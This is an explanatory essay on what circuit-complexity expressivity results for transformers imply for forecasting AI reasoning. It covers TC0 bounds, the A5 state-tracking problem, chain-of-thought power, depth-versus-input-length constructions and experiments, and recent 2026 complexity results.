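# What Expressivity Results Imply for Forecasting AI Reasoning

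## What expressivity results prove about transformers

An expressivity result is a theorem about which problems a neural network architecture can solve with some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. Most current work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. Theorists formally define an idealised transformer and compare it with the abstract machines of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time, memory or circuitry they require.

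Expressivity results appeal to forecasters because a proof that no transformer of a certain shape can solve a problem covers every future model of that shape, however much data and money go into it. Benchmark trends describe only models that already exist. But the proofs concern idealised networks and inputs of unlimited length, so turning a theorem into a prediction about any actual system takes a good deal of further work.

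### The forward pass as a shallow circuit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention first gives each position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

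All positions in a layer can update at once, because each needs only the previous layer's output. A model with 100 layers therefore performs 100 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand. A longer prompt only adds work to each round, since there are more vectors to update and more terms in each average.

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates that operates on bits. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them a signal passes through on the longest route to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the class TC0, the depth stays constant, like a transformer's number of layers, while the size may grow as any polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on). TC0 circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where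 a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. All of these gates except NOT can take any number of inputs.

The central theorem is that, in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose arithmetic uses on the order of log n bits, can solve only problems in TC0. "Solve" here means giving the right yes-or-no answer on every input of every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which simulate the transformer with a circuit. They construct a small circuit for each operation in a layer, join these circuits, and stack the result once per layer. The difficult operation is attention's average over n numbers, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. Each layer's circuit therefore has constant depth, and so does the whole stack, because the number of layers is fixed.

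The choice to model transformers with log n bits of precision affects what they can compute. A position in a million-token input takes 20 bits to write down, so precision of this order lets the network represent positions and counts. With a constant number of bits, a weight of 1/n rounds to zero once n is large enough, and the network cannot average evenly over the input. Constant-precision transformers are limited to AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates.

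TC0 is an upper bound on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, and the bound may be loose. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with n. Real models have vectors of fixed length, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) records a conjecture that such models cannot solve some TC0 problems. Showing that a problem is in TC0 therefore does not guarantee that a forward pass can solve it.

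Above TC0 lie four larger classes that recur throughout this literature.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority gates | Are more than half the bits in this string 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows as log n, with two-input gates | Which state does a fixed finite-state machine end in after n symbols? |
| L | A program with about log n bits of working memory, enough for a few pointers into the input | In a diagram where one arrow leaves each point, does following the arrows from A lead to B? |
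| NL | The same memory, plus the right to guess; the answer is yes if some run of guesses succeeds | In a diagram where many arrows may leave each point, is there any route from A to B? |
| P | A program whose running time is polynomial in n | Can a set of facts and if-then rules all hold together (Horn-clause satisfiability)? |

Each class contains the one above it in the table. Complexity theorists believe that the classes containing TC0 are strictly larger than it, but they have no proof. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, so if a shallow circuit could solve it, shallow circuits could solve every problem in the class. Simulating finite-state machines is complete for NC1, finding a route along arrows is complete for NL, and Horn-clause satisfiability is complete for P. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*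 that a transformer that answers immediately therefore cannot solve any of these problems if the problem's class is larger than TC0.

### State tracking, from the shell game to A5

The NC1 example has become the standard test of transformers, usually under the name "state tracking", which means working out the final state of a system after a sequence of updates whose order matters. In a shell game, for example, someone lines up five cups and makes n swaps, each between two cups, and the player has to name the final arrangement.

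With two cups the game is trivial, because only the number of swaps matters and majority gates are good at counting. With more cups, the order of the swaps also matters. If the ball starts under the first cup, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2.

The formal version is the A5 word problem. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, called permutations. The 60 that can be made with an even number of swaps are called even permutations, and they form the group A5. Given a sequence of n even permutations, the task is to find the single permutation that results from applying them in order. Each even permutation takes at most four swaps, so a player who could follow five cups through a game of any length could also solve the A5 word problem.

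David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof uses two permutations, σ and τ, in a sequence that applies σ, applies τ, undoes σ, and then undoes τ. If σ and its undoing are both left out, τ is applied and then undone, so every cup returns to its starting place. The same happens if τ and its undoing are left out. The cups end up moved only when both permutations are present, so the sequence computes a logical AND, with a particular rearrangement standing for true and no change standing for false.

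With five objects, some choices of σ and τ make the net effect of σ, τ, σ⁻¹, τ⁻¹ a rearrangement that can serve as σ or τ in a larger copy of the same sequence, to any level of nesting. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a logical formula of depth d becomes roughly 4^d permutations, which is polynomial in n when d grows as log n. A constant-depth circuit for composing permutations in A5 would therefore give constant-depth circuits for all of NC1. With four or fewer objects, a few levels of nesting always return every object to its starting place, and constant-depth circuits can track the rearrangements.

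The moves can be combined in parallel. Multiplying neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds, which is why the problem lies inside NC1. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed. How many moves a model with a given number of layers could handle is a separate calculation. Whether some other method avoids the growing number of rounds is an open mathematical question, equivalent to whether TC0 equals NC1.

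### What writing tokens adds

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes, and reads back, before it answers. Within one forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. When the model emits a token, the result of the top layer re-enters at the bottom, and the next pass can build on it, which makes the computation deeper. A model with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens can perform up to 5,000 sequential rounds of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each token as a kind of recurrent state, by analogy with older networks that carried memory from one step to the next.

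In the shell game, the model can write down the arrangement of the cups after every swap. Each new token then depends only on the previous arrangement and one swap, so the network can look it up in a finite table. Tracking n swaps, which seemed to require depth that grows with n, then takes n easy steps.

How much power this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. If the number grows only as log n, it adds almost none. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such transformers stay within L. Kolaitis and Sengupta, drawing also on work by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, give a tighter limit of TC0 for those with log n bits of precision. The tighter limit holds because a chain of log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary has only polynomially many possible values. A shallow circuit can therefore hold a copy of the network for every possible chain, check in parallel whether each token is the one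 the network would have produced at that point, and output the answer from the one chain that passes. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

With a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer can recognize every regular language, meaning it can answer any yes-or-no question that a finite-state machine can answer in one pass over the input. The A5 word problem is one such question, and the machine for it has 60 states. The transformer's power is still limited, because an ordinary program can do anything a transformer can do with linearly many tokens, using roughly n² time and memory proportional to n.

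Both facts are instances of a general result. Write CoT(t) for the problems that transformers can solve with t tokens of reasoning, where t may depend on n. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t steps, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The square comes from attention, since each new token has to take in all the earlier ones. If t may be any polynomial in n, both ends of the formula become P. Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought thus solve exactly the problems in P, neither more nor less.

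The proof of the left-hand inclusion constructs a transformer in which each token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote, and the direction it moved along its tape. The difficult part is recovering the symbol at the machine's current tape position, because the transformer has no tape. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to compute the current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and copies the symbol written at that step.

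However, attention produces averages, so at step i the network has x/i instead of the place x itself, and the divisor changes from step to step. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with the layer-norm hash, which converts the pair (x/i, 1/i) into a vector of length one. Dividing both entries by i doesn't change the vector's direction, so the result depends only on x, and comparing two such vectors shows whether they represent the same place.

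A polynomial number of tokens can still be very large. A quadratic number is enough to find a route through a diagram of points connected by arrows, which suggests something like 100 million tokens for a diagram with 10,000 points and connections. Merrill and Sabharwal call a polynomial number of passes through a large model likely intractable in practice. Their construction shows that a number of tokens is sufficient, but showing that a particular problem needs that many takes a different kind of proof.

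### Reading the theorems correctly

An upper bound, such as the TC0 theorem, limits every possible setting of the weights, while a construction, such as the Turing machine simulation, gives one setting that works. Upper bounds transfer better to real models, so forecasts of what a transformer cannot do are better supported than forecasts of what it can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised attention that averages evenly over the best-matching positions, and a slightly altered form of the normalisation step between layers. The full Turing machine simulation also bars a position from attending to itself. Their upper bounds hold with or without these changes.

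Some limits are unconditional. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, so a constant-precision forward pass cannot decide at every length whether a string has more 1s than 0s. The limit on A5 holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ. The limits for route-finding and Horn clauses are also conditional, but they rest on weaker assumptions, since NL and P could be larger than TC0 even if NC1 were not.

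Expressivity is also distinct from learnability. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) trained transformers to track all 120 permutations of five objects. Two- and six-layer models got at most 14.4% of strings of length 40 exactly right, though that length was within their training range. Training evidently missed whatever solutions existed. The theorem does not explain this failure, because a big enough shallow circuit can handle length 40, or any other single length. The transformers also failed on simpler groups, for which shallow circuits exist at every length. Beyond the training length, they got at most three strings in a thousand exactly right, while an LSTM, an older recurrent network, made no errors.

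### Whether TC0 and NC1 are known to differ

Much depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, so its status needs checking after a year in which AI systems settled many old problems. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described even whether TC0 equals P as an open question. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have answered that question, so there was no such proof at the time.

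On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that resolved 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) highlights one that proves programs with logarithmic memory gain nothing from random choices. In November William Hoza posted a proof that NL equals UL, a version of NL in which at most one run of guesses may succeed. The proof is listed in *All reports in year 2026* (ECCC, 2026), from an electronic archive of new work in complexity theory. Each result shows that two classes just above NC1 are equal, but neither separates TC0 from any other class.

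The lower bound Anthropic released in late November, a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, does not help either. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow called the proof the most important complexity result of the year so far, but explained that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones.

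The conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 appears to have still been open at the start of December 2026, judging by the titles and opening lines of ECCC reports from early October to 21 November. These include stronger lower bounds for constant-depth circuits without majority gates, and an improved lower bound for general circuits, from 3.1n to 3.5n gates, but no separation of TC0 from NC1.

The smaller question might not stay open for long, but experts disagree about how soon such proofs will come. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that a proof of P ≠ NP now feels close, and he expected many more lower bounds. Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expected no such proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle the smaller question.

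Separating TC0 from NC1 looks like the nearer target, and in one respect known lower bounds are very close to what it requires. Researchers have proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c roughly 2.41, to compute whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, holding for every c above 1, would separate the two classes.

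A proof that the classes differ would change few forecasts, because forecasters already assume they do. It would only make the A5 limit unconditional. A proof that they are equal would matter much more, because shallow circuits for the five-cup game would then exist at every length, and the theoretical case that a forward pass cannot track state would no longer hold. But those circuits might be enormous, and a transformer with vectors of fixed length might still be unable to simulate them.

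## From theorem to forecast, worked on depth and input length

If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails at state tracking once its inputs are long enough. A forecast about an actual model also needs a specific input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle without a chain of thought. They proved that transformers can handle certain lengths, then trained networks to measure what lengths they handled in practice.

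### Combining updates in pairs

Merrill and Sabharwal built the pairwise multiplication of neighbouring permutations out of transformer layers and extended it to every finite-state machine.

Each input symbol acts on such a machine like a small table that lists the next state for each current state. Two tables in a row combine into one table of the same size. A given machine has finitely many possible tables, so a feed-forward network can store the result of combining any two. The A5 word problem has 60 tables, one for each even permutation, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs to store.

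At the start, each position holds the table for its own symbol. In the first round, attention copies the table at each odd-numbered position to the even-numbered position after it, where the feed-forward network looks up the combination of the two tables. Later rounds ignore the odd-numbered positions. The second round does the same with the remaining positions, each of which now covers two symbols. For an input of n symbols, about log2 n rounds produce one table for the whole input, and the entry for the machine's starting state gives its final state.

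Most inputs cannot be paired off evenly in every round, so an end marker after the last symbol collects the leftovers. With 13 symbols, the last symbol has no partner in the first round, so the marker takes its table. The other 12 symbols form six blocks of two, then three blocks of four. The marker takes the last block of four, and the other two form a block of eight, which the marker takes next. Each block comes earlier in the input than what the marker already holds, so the marker places it in front.

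A round needs four layers, because finding the partner, looking up the combination and clearing away old values are separate steps. (A transformer layer adds its output to a position's vector, so the network has to subtract an old value before it can reuse the space.) One further round and a last layer to read off the answer bring the total to

4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. In this version every round has its own weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a looped version, which reuses one block of weights in every round. It has to work out afresh which positions are still active, which involves a seven-layer routine for division, and it needs 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 layers.

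The method works for any operation where the grouping of the items does not affect the result. If b layers can combine two items, then roughly b × log2 n layers can combine n of them. Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether this covers multiplying a long list of matrices with arbitrary whole-number entries, because it is unclear whether a transformer can multiply even two such matrices in a fixed number of layers.

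### From layers to input length

Solving the formula for input length gives a length that a fixed number of layers can certainly handle. Merrill and Sabharwal use two examples from 2024: 32 layers, as in the smaller Llama 3.1 and OLMo models, and 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B. With 32 layers, subtracting the five leaves 27, enough for six rounds of four, so the network can handle 2⁶ = 64 symbols. With 80 layers, it can complete 18 rounds and handle 2¹⁸ = 262,144 symbols.

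Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives higher figures, 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding and so assumes a network can carry out 6.75 or 18.75 rounds. Their formal corollary gives figures that are too low, 54 and about 220,000. The construction itself gives 64 and 262,144, though the differences hardly matter to the argument.

All of these numbers depend on the construction. For the same task and number of layers, the looped version guarantees only 4 symbols at 32 layers and 256 at 80. The numbers are lower bounds, so a better proof can only raise them, and a cleverer construction might guarantee far more than 64 symbols.

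They also assume that the network is wide enough (width is the length of its vectors and the size of its feed-forward networks). The width needed depends on the size of the machine, not the length of the input. A machine with ten states can have as many as ten billion different tables, and a network that stored the result for every pair of tables would need 10²⁰ entries. For a real 32-layer model, "any regular language" therefore means any language that a small machine can recognise.

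### The same calculation for finding a route

Merrill and Sabharwal treat route-finding in a similar way. The input is a grid of 0s and 1s that records which of n points have an arrow between them, and the question is whether the arrows lead from one given point to another. After successive rounds, the network has computed whether each pair of points is connected by a route of at most 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on. Each round doubles the maximum route length because, for example, a route of at most 16 steps from i to j exists exactly when some point k can be reached from i in at most 8 steps and j can be reached from k in at most 8.

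Each round takes two layers, and the rest of the procedure takes 18. A network with 32 layers can fit seven rounds, enough for any diagram with up to 128 points. With 80 layers the limit is 2.1 billion points, which Merrill and Sabharwal describe as practically unbounded.

However, the network must check every combination of start, midpoint and end, and store the results. The construction does this with n³ padding tokens, which are blank tokens that only give the network more positions to compute with. That means about 2.1 million padding tokens for 128 points, on top of the grid's 16,384 entries, and roughly 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points.

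A context window of one million tokens has room for only 99 points, and 32 layers are enough for those. Adding layers to such a model would not let it handle larger diagrams by this method. The construction also uses some attention heads that attend to the whole input, and models that generate text do not have such heads. The figure of 2.1 billion therefore should not appear in a forecast about real systems, although the layer count behind it is correct.

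### Why the theorems do not locate the failure

The 64-symbol result shows that some 32-layer transformer can track state at that length. If its conjecture holds, the impossibility theorem shows that no 32-layer transformer of fixed width can do so at every length. Both results are consistent with a network that first fails at 65 symbols or one that first fails at 65 million.

The theorems also leave the rate of growth open. They show that log2 n rounds are enough and, given the conjecture, that no constant number is. A requirement that grew more slowly than log n would be consistent with both results. A network could also combine tables four at a time instead of two, which would halve the number of rounds but require storing about 13 million results for A5 instead of 3,600.

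A proof that some specific depth fails at some specific input length would need techniques that complexity theorists lack. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits a central open problem, and notes that researchers lack strong bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. Modern language models are far deeper than that. Even a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would show the length at which a given depth fails only if it came with usable constants. For now, that length has to be estimated from experiments.

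### Measuring the constant on A5

Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the A5 word problem. The network had to output the product of all the permutations so far at every position. This is more than the theorem requires, because its construction produces only one answer at the end. In one series, they kept the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. In the other, they kept the depth at 6 layers and repeatedly doubled the width from 128 to 1,024. They used 100 million sequences for training.

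For each network they found the last position at which it still gave the right answer at least 95% of the time on held-out sequences. They then took the best run for each combination of depth and width. With d for the number of layers, w for the width and n for the length reached, the best-fitting lines were

d = 4.8 log2 n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log2 w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

where an r² of 1 would mean a perfect fit. According to the depth line, doubling the input length takes about five more layers. According to the width line, doubling the width adds only about seven symbols. If that line continued, a six-layer network would need vectors with more than 10⁴³ entries to reach 1,000 symbols.

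Solving the depth line for n allows a comparison with the guaranteed lengths.

| Layers | Symbols guaranteed by the construction | Symbols implied by the A5 depth fit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 18 | 8 | 132 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |
| 32 | 64 | about 1,000 (extrapolated) |
| 80 | 262,144 | about 1 million (extrapolated) |

Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the trained networks use depth slightly less efficiently than they could, because they need 4.8 more layers for each doubling of input length, against 4 in the construction. But the line fitted to the trained networks starts about 20 layers lower, and over the tested range this matters much more than the difference in slope. The construction would need 41 layers to handle 313 symbols, while the fit gives 24, and the lines do not cross until about 109 layers. The theorem was thus a good guide to how depth and length are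 related, but the input length it gave for 24 layers was too low by a factor of 20.

The fit gives a testable forecast that a 32-layer network of width 512, trained in the same way, should reach about 1,000 symbols, and that each further layer should add about 15%. This extrapolates in both depth and input length. The deepest network had 24 layers, and although Merrill and Sabharwal mention sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, training stopped at 128 symbols in some runs and 512 in the others, according to their appendix.

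Small changes in the slope also change the forecast noticeably at this distance. Tilting the line around its midpoint to match the construction's slope of 4 layers per doubling would put the 32-layer network at about 1,600 symbols. Tilting it equally far the other way would put it at about 700.

The number of runs also differed between depths. The 24-layer networks in the first batch reached the maximum length of 128, so Merrill and Sabharwal ran three more with longer sequences. That gave eight runs at 24 layers but only three at 9, 15 and 21 layers. The best of eight runs will usually beat the best of three, which probably made the deepest networks look somewhat better than they should. Taking the best run is reasonable for testing what a given depth makes possible, but a typical run would reach a shorter length.

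The evidence on width is weaker than its r² suggests, because it covers only four widths, over which the length reached rises from about 9 symbols to 30. Over that range, exponential growth looks much like polynomial growth. A power law drawn through the two ends of the fitted line stays within about three symbols of it. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the theory requires only that width grow faster than any polynomial in n. The results are consistent with that, but it would be hard to tell from them if the theory were wrong.

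### What can break between theorem and forecast

One danger is that training never finds the solution. Merrill and Sabharwal's networks could not learn from long sequences directly, and succeeded only with a curriculum that began with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that while a network gets the early positions wrong, the later ones add mostly noise to its training. The six-layer transformers in *The Lagrangian Brain* failed on strings of length 40, which is consistent with the fit's estimate of about 23 symbols at that depth, although the two tasks differ somewhat.

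A language model isn't trained on such a curriculum for A5, and it must also use its layers to process everything else in the prompt. The forecast of 1,000 symbols is therefore probably too optimistic for a 32-layer model trained on ordinary text. However, such models are usually several times wider than 512, and no experiment here varied depth and width together.

The idealised attention in Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions is another weak point. It ignores every position except those with the highest score, whereas real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. If one position among 1,000 scores 5 points higher than all the others, softmax gives it only about 13% of the weight. It needs a lead of about 9 points to get 90%, or about 16 in an input of a million tokens.

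To find the nearest active position, the construction gives later positions slightly higher scores. Around position 1,000, the scores of two neighbours differ by only about a billionth. Representing such a difference takes about 30 bits of precision, while large models commonly compute with 16 bits or fewer. The weights would also have to be enormous for softmax to give one neighbour clearly more attention than the other.

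The construction is still some evidence. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax attention can simulate most kinds of hard attention, given suitable position encodings or other devices. The trained networks also learned some workable solution, at least for a few hundred symbols. But the figure of 262,144 symbols at 80 layers comes from the idealised model, and no experiment has come close to checking it. Kolaitis and Sengupta also warn that layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the vectors, can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how theorists model it.

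Another problem is that the impossibility theorem concerns the hardest inputs, while a forecast usually concerns typical ones. Suppose one symbol in ten resets a machine to its starting state. The network needs only the symbols since the last reset. In a random input, the last reset is more than 100 symbols back only about three times in 100,000, so a network that can combine 100 symbols will almost always be right, however long the input. Route-finding also has easy cases. Four rounds are enough for a diagram of any size if each point is within 16 steps of every point it can reach.

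A random A5 sequence offers no such shortcut. If a network misses a single permutation, all 60 answers remain equally likely. This makes A5 a clean test of the theory, but it doesn't represent most tasks people give language models. How well the forecast applies to another task depends on whether that task is hard on average.

Finally, the conjecture could be false, in which case we could no longer claim that every fixed depth fails at some length. The guarantee of 64 symbols would still hold because it rests on an explicit construction, and the A5 fit would be unaffected because it is a measurement.

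### Two hardness hypotheses that failed

Computer scientists had relied on two hypotheses about running time for decades when both were disproved in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. The hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

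*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean, while Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the argument.

The algorithm computes selected entries of the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. Earlier methods either computed the entire product or computed the needed entries one at a time. The new algorithm uses Don Coppersmith's 1982 fast multiplication method but skips the operations that serve only unwanted entries. Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this type.

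The case for these hypotheses resembled the case for TC0 ≠ NC1. Decades of effort had produced only tiny improvements, yet the new algorithm adapts multiplication techniques that had been in print for over forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

Researchers had also linked many problems by reductions, which show that a fast algorithm for one problem would give a fast algorithm for another. Because of these links, a single algorithm could refute several related hypotheses at once, and one did. Until then, the number of problems that had resisted improvement had looked like a large body of evidence. The NC1-complete problems are also linked by reductions.

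Researchers had proved that certain kinds of algorithm could do no better than the textbook methods. For example, shortest-path algorithms that only add and compare the lengths of routes need about n³ steps. Those proofs are still correct, but they do not cover the new algorithm, which converts the distances into a different problem, counting triangles in a network without distances. The known limits on AC0 circuits are similarly narrow, since they do not apply once a circuit may use majority gates.

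*Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) lowered the shortest-paths exponent to 2.9964 on 15 October. *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (Majdoddin, 2026), also in October, reached 2.9945 for shortest paths and 1.9945 for 3SUM. In November, *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (Essayag and Zabokritskiy, 2026) reached about 2.9930 for shortest paths.

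Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed as an open question whether k-SUM, which asks for k numbers that add up to zero, could also be solved faster than expected. On 17 November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gave faster algorithms for every odd k, which undermined more of the hypotheses. Its new solution to 3SUM takes about five pages and does not use matrix multiplication.

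Some hardness conjectures have survived. The new algorithms do not affect the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to find a satisfying assignment for a logical formula. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) cites several recent proofs of another hardness conjecture, VP ≠ VNP.

The refutations barely change forecasts of running time. For a network of a million points, n^2.9995 is less than 1% below n³, and n^2.9930 is about 9% below. These figures exclude overhead, and Essayag and Zabokritskiy's algorithm uses its fast routine only for extremely large inputs. A forecaster who assumed that the time to find all shortest paths grows as n³ would have been right for every practical purpose, even though the hypothesis was false.

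A refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1 would look more dramatic, because the depth needed for A5 would be constant instead of growing with n. But its practical effect would depend on how large that constant is. If the new method needed a 500-layer transformer, it would use fewer layers than combining in pairs only for inputs longer than about 10³⁷ symbols.

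## Which tasks need step-by-step computation

Few of the tasks people give language models resemble the A5 word problem, so a forecaster needs a way to tell which ones require a chain of thought. Theorists use three main tests, which check whether the task lies outside TC0, how many parts of the input can change the answer on their own, and how much information must pass from the early part of the input to the late part. The tests give different results even for simple counting tasks, and some justify stronger forecasts than others.

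### Circuit depth, sensitivity and information flow

The circuit test is the TC0 theorem, which implies that no transformer can solve a task outside TC0 in one forward pass for inputs of all lengths. The theorem gives no reason to expect failure on tasks inside TC0, but transformers still fail on some tasks that are well inside it.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traced some of these failures to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function on a given string is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the answer. Parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) is as sensitive as a function can be, because every flip changes the answer. Majority is much less sensitive, because a flip matters only when the 1s and 0s are nearly tied. In a random string of 100 bits, flipping any bit changes the answer for parity, but on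 average only about eight of the bits would change the answer for majority if flipped.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must be at a very steep minimum of the loss, where slight changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. Training rarely finds such a minimum on long inputs. In their experiments, longer inputs made the loss landscape steeper for parity but not noticeably for majority. A chain of thought removes this difficulty for parity, since each running parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit.

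Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that other tasks have the same problem. The middle digits of a product are highly sensitive, unlike the digits of a sum. A transformer they trained on 12-digit multiplication got the digits at both ends right but made many more errors in the middle. They also proved that a finite-state machine's task is highly sensitive exactly when it lies outside AC0. One such task is the A5 word problem, where replacing any one permutation with a different one changes the product.

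Graph reachability, the route-finding problem, can be as sensitive as parity because a graph can encode a string of bits. The graph has an "even" row of points and an "odd" row. Each 0 in the string adds arrows to the next point in the same row, and each 1 adds arrows to the next point in the other row. A route from the start of the even row to the end of the odd row then exists exactly when the number of 1s is odd.

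The information-flow test comes from Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*. They call their model of a transformer a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Attention in a language model only looks backwards, so all processing of the prefix happens without knowledge of the suffix. The BAPO must then produce the answer from the suffix and two limited channels:

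- a summary of the prefix, at most a bits long, that does not depend on the suffix (a is the prefix bandwidth);
- at most b individual tokens from the prefix, selected in light of the suffix (b is the attention bandwidth).

The decision to fetch a token can depend on that token, its position and the suffix, but not on the rest of the prefix. If more than b tokens qualify, the BAPO receives an arbitrary b of them. The BAPO must give the right answer wherever the input is split into prefix and suffix. A task is BAPO-easy if some constant a and b are enough for every input length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

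Looking up the token at a stated position is easy because it only requires fetching one token. Simulating any finite-state machine is also easy, because the summary can be the machine's current state. Storing that state takes one bit for parity and six bits for the 60 states of A5.

Majority is hard for a BAPO because the summary of the prefix has to distinguish about n different counts of ones, which takes about log2 n bits. If a prefix with 40 ones and another with 41 had the same summary, the BAPO could not tell them apart, even though some suffix would give only one of them a majority. Schnabel and colleagues proved that fetching tokens does not remove this requirement unless the number fetched grows almost as fast as n. Reachability needs far more bandwidth, since a BAPO fails on a graph with m arrows if both bandwidths grow more slowly than the cube root of m.

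| Task | Circuit depth | Sensitivity | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | In TC0 | Highest possible | Easy (1 bit) |
| Majority | In TC0 | Low, about √n | Hard (about log2 n bits) |
| Multiplication, middle digit | In TC0 | High | Unclassified, probably hard |
| Graph reachability | Outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NL | High for some graphs | Hard |
| A5 word problem | Outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1 | High | Easy (6 bits) |

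Schnabel and colleagues do not classify multiplication. If the input is cut between the two numbers, the second number determines which digits of the first contribute to the middle of the product, and typically about half of them do. This suggests, but does not prove, that neither a short summary of the first number nor a few digits fetched from it would be enough.

### Where the tests disagree

Parity passes the circuit and information-flow tests, yet transformers are hard to train on it without intermediate steps. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to compute parity in one pass. When trained only on the final answer, the networks got 66% of 8-bit strings right and did no better than chance on longer ones. When the training also supplied the correct running parity at every position, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy, at lengths up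 to 256. The architecture can evidently represent the solution. High sensitivity therefore predicts difficulty with ordinary training, which a better training signal can sometimes overcome.

For the majority task, only the information-flow test predicts difficulty. Schnabel and colleagues found that versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, answering without reasoning, did no better than chance on 200-bit inputs. Similarly, with hotel reviews, the models were much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most were positive, even though they could judge each review by itself.

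It is less clear that bandwidth explains the failure. For a 200-bit input, majority needs a summary of only eight bits, compared with six for the supposedly easy A5 problem. If bandwidth were the cause, a model whose vectors contain thousands of numbers would have to be unable to pass on eight bits reliably. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that language models' usable bandwidth is a small constant, but they do not know why. Another possibility is that training on ordinary text gives models little practice at exact counting.

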